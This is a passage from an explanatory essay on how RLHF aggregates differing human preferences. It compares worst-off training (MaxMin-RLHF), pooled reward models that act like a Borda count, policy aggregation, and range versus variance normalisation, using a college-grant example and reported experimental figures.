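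D'Aspremont and Gevers suspect that anyone who can compare people's gains can also compare their levels. If they are right, people will usually have enough information to apply either the sum or the worst-off rule, and choosing between them is a moral question.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-off rule to language models. It groups people by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then refitting the reward models. Each training step then improves the language model for the group that currently has the lowest average reward. *MPO* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to using a weighted sum whose weights are always set to make the total as low as possible.

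Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes. A single reward model trained on equal numbers from each group predicted the groups' preferences with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

In a test on only 50 prompts, a language model trained by the worst-off rule beat the original model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A language model trained with a single reward model, fitted to an even split of users, scored 56.0% and 52.0%. This is the fairer comparison, because the users behind the worst-off version were also evenly divided. When the single reward model was fitted to a ten-to-one majority instead, the scores were 55.1% and 45.1%.

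Which group counts as worst-off depends on each reward model's zero point, which preferences don't determine. Adding 5 to one group's rewards could redirect the training to the other group without changing any predicted choices. Developers could instead use each group's win rate over the original model, as in the test. Both groups would then start at 50%, but this assumes that equal win rates mean equal benefits.

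### What pooled preferences measure

Developers more often pool everyone's comparisons and train one reward model on them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if people compare randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others. This amounts to a Borda count, so people can gain by misreporting their preferences.

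In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students applying to college, and most users are well off and would rather not hear about a grant for poorer students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%. The average gain is 3.2 units, but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it lower. If poorer students gained only 2 units, the average would be a loss of 0.4, but every comparison would come out the same. They prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The reward model does get the order right when individual utilities vary around the average in the same, reasonably regular way for every answer.

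Pooling different goals causes the same problem. A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgments preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, while one trained on harmlessness alone did so for 3.7%. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the bottom 1% of that range. This reduced the share of harmful preferences from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

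Later researchers have tried to extract more information from people's comparisons or to rely on less of it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) divides the best possible average utility by the average that a training method achieves. It assumes that people choose more consistently when more is at stake, which gives much better guarantees than assuming that they never make mistakes. The guarantees therefore depend on inferring how strongly people prefer an option from how consistently they choose it. The ratio is also meaningful only if utilities have a real zero and a common unit.

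*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses voting rules instead. It measures how highly a person ranks a policy by the share of possible policies they rank below it. Rescaling the person's rewards doesn't change this share, but the share can't show that a decision matters far more to one person than to another.

### Normalising by range or variance

Another approach gives everyone's utilities the same spread before adding them. Range normalisation sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for variance normalisation, mainly as a way to weigh moral theories against one another.

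Suppose there are ten options. Ann thinks five are perfect and five are worthless, while Ben thinks one is perfect, one is worthless and the other eight are halfway between. When they disagree about which of two options is better, range normalisation gives Ann a gap of 1 and Ben a gap of nearly always 0.5, so Ann nearly always wins. Dividing by their standard deviations, 0.50 and 0.22, turns those gaps into 2.0 and 2.2, so Ben nearly always wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject range normalisation because it favours people who sort everything into two classes.

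They argue for variance normalisation on the grounds that everyone should have an equal say. Someone who rates all options equally has no influence on the result, so they measure a person's influence by the distance between that person's ratings and the nearest set of equal ratings. When the ratings of n options are treated as a point in n-dimensional space, the straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving everyone's ratings the same variance gives everyone equal influence. They also show that variance normalisation is the only method under which a small increase in anyone's weight brings that person the same expected benefit. But they acknowledge that other measures of distance are possible, and that one of these leads back to range normalisation.

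The result also depends on which options we include when normalising. If we include only the options at hand, we can end up ranking A over B, B over C and C over A, and we treat every decision as equally important to everyone. GDPO similarly treats every prompt as equally important to each goal, because it standardises each goal's rewards within each group of answers. Safety rewards therefore have the same spread for a request for a joke as for a question about a drug dose. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to normalise over all the decisions someone might face, which avoids both problems but requires a judgment about how likely each option is to arise.

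Sen had already objected that rules such as range normalisation are arbitrary, since other rules treat people just as symmetrically. A collaborator on the search for a principled method writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed". The more serious objection is that equalising the spread uses statistics to settle a moral question. The grant example has only two options, so normalising over them gives every student the same gap between the two. The poorer students' much larger stake no longer counts, and the decision becomes a majority vote against the grant. Normalising over many decisions would help only if the poorer students' stakes were unusually high in this one. If they had more at stake in most decisions, their utilities would have a larger standard deviation, and dividing by it would shrink their claims.

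Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes for normalisation: to discover how utilities really compare, to limit the influence of extreme preferences for fairness, or to provide a workable scale when no real comparison exists. The objection rules out the first, because the spread of Ann's utilities can't show how much anything matters to her compared with Ben. It doesn't rule out the other two, but anyone who normalises for those reasons has to argue that people should have an equal say even when some have more to lose than others.
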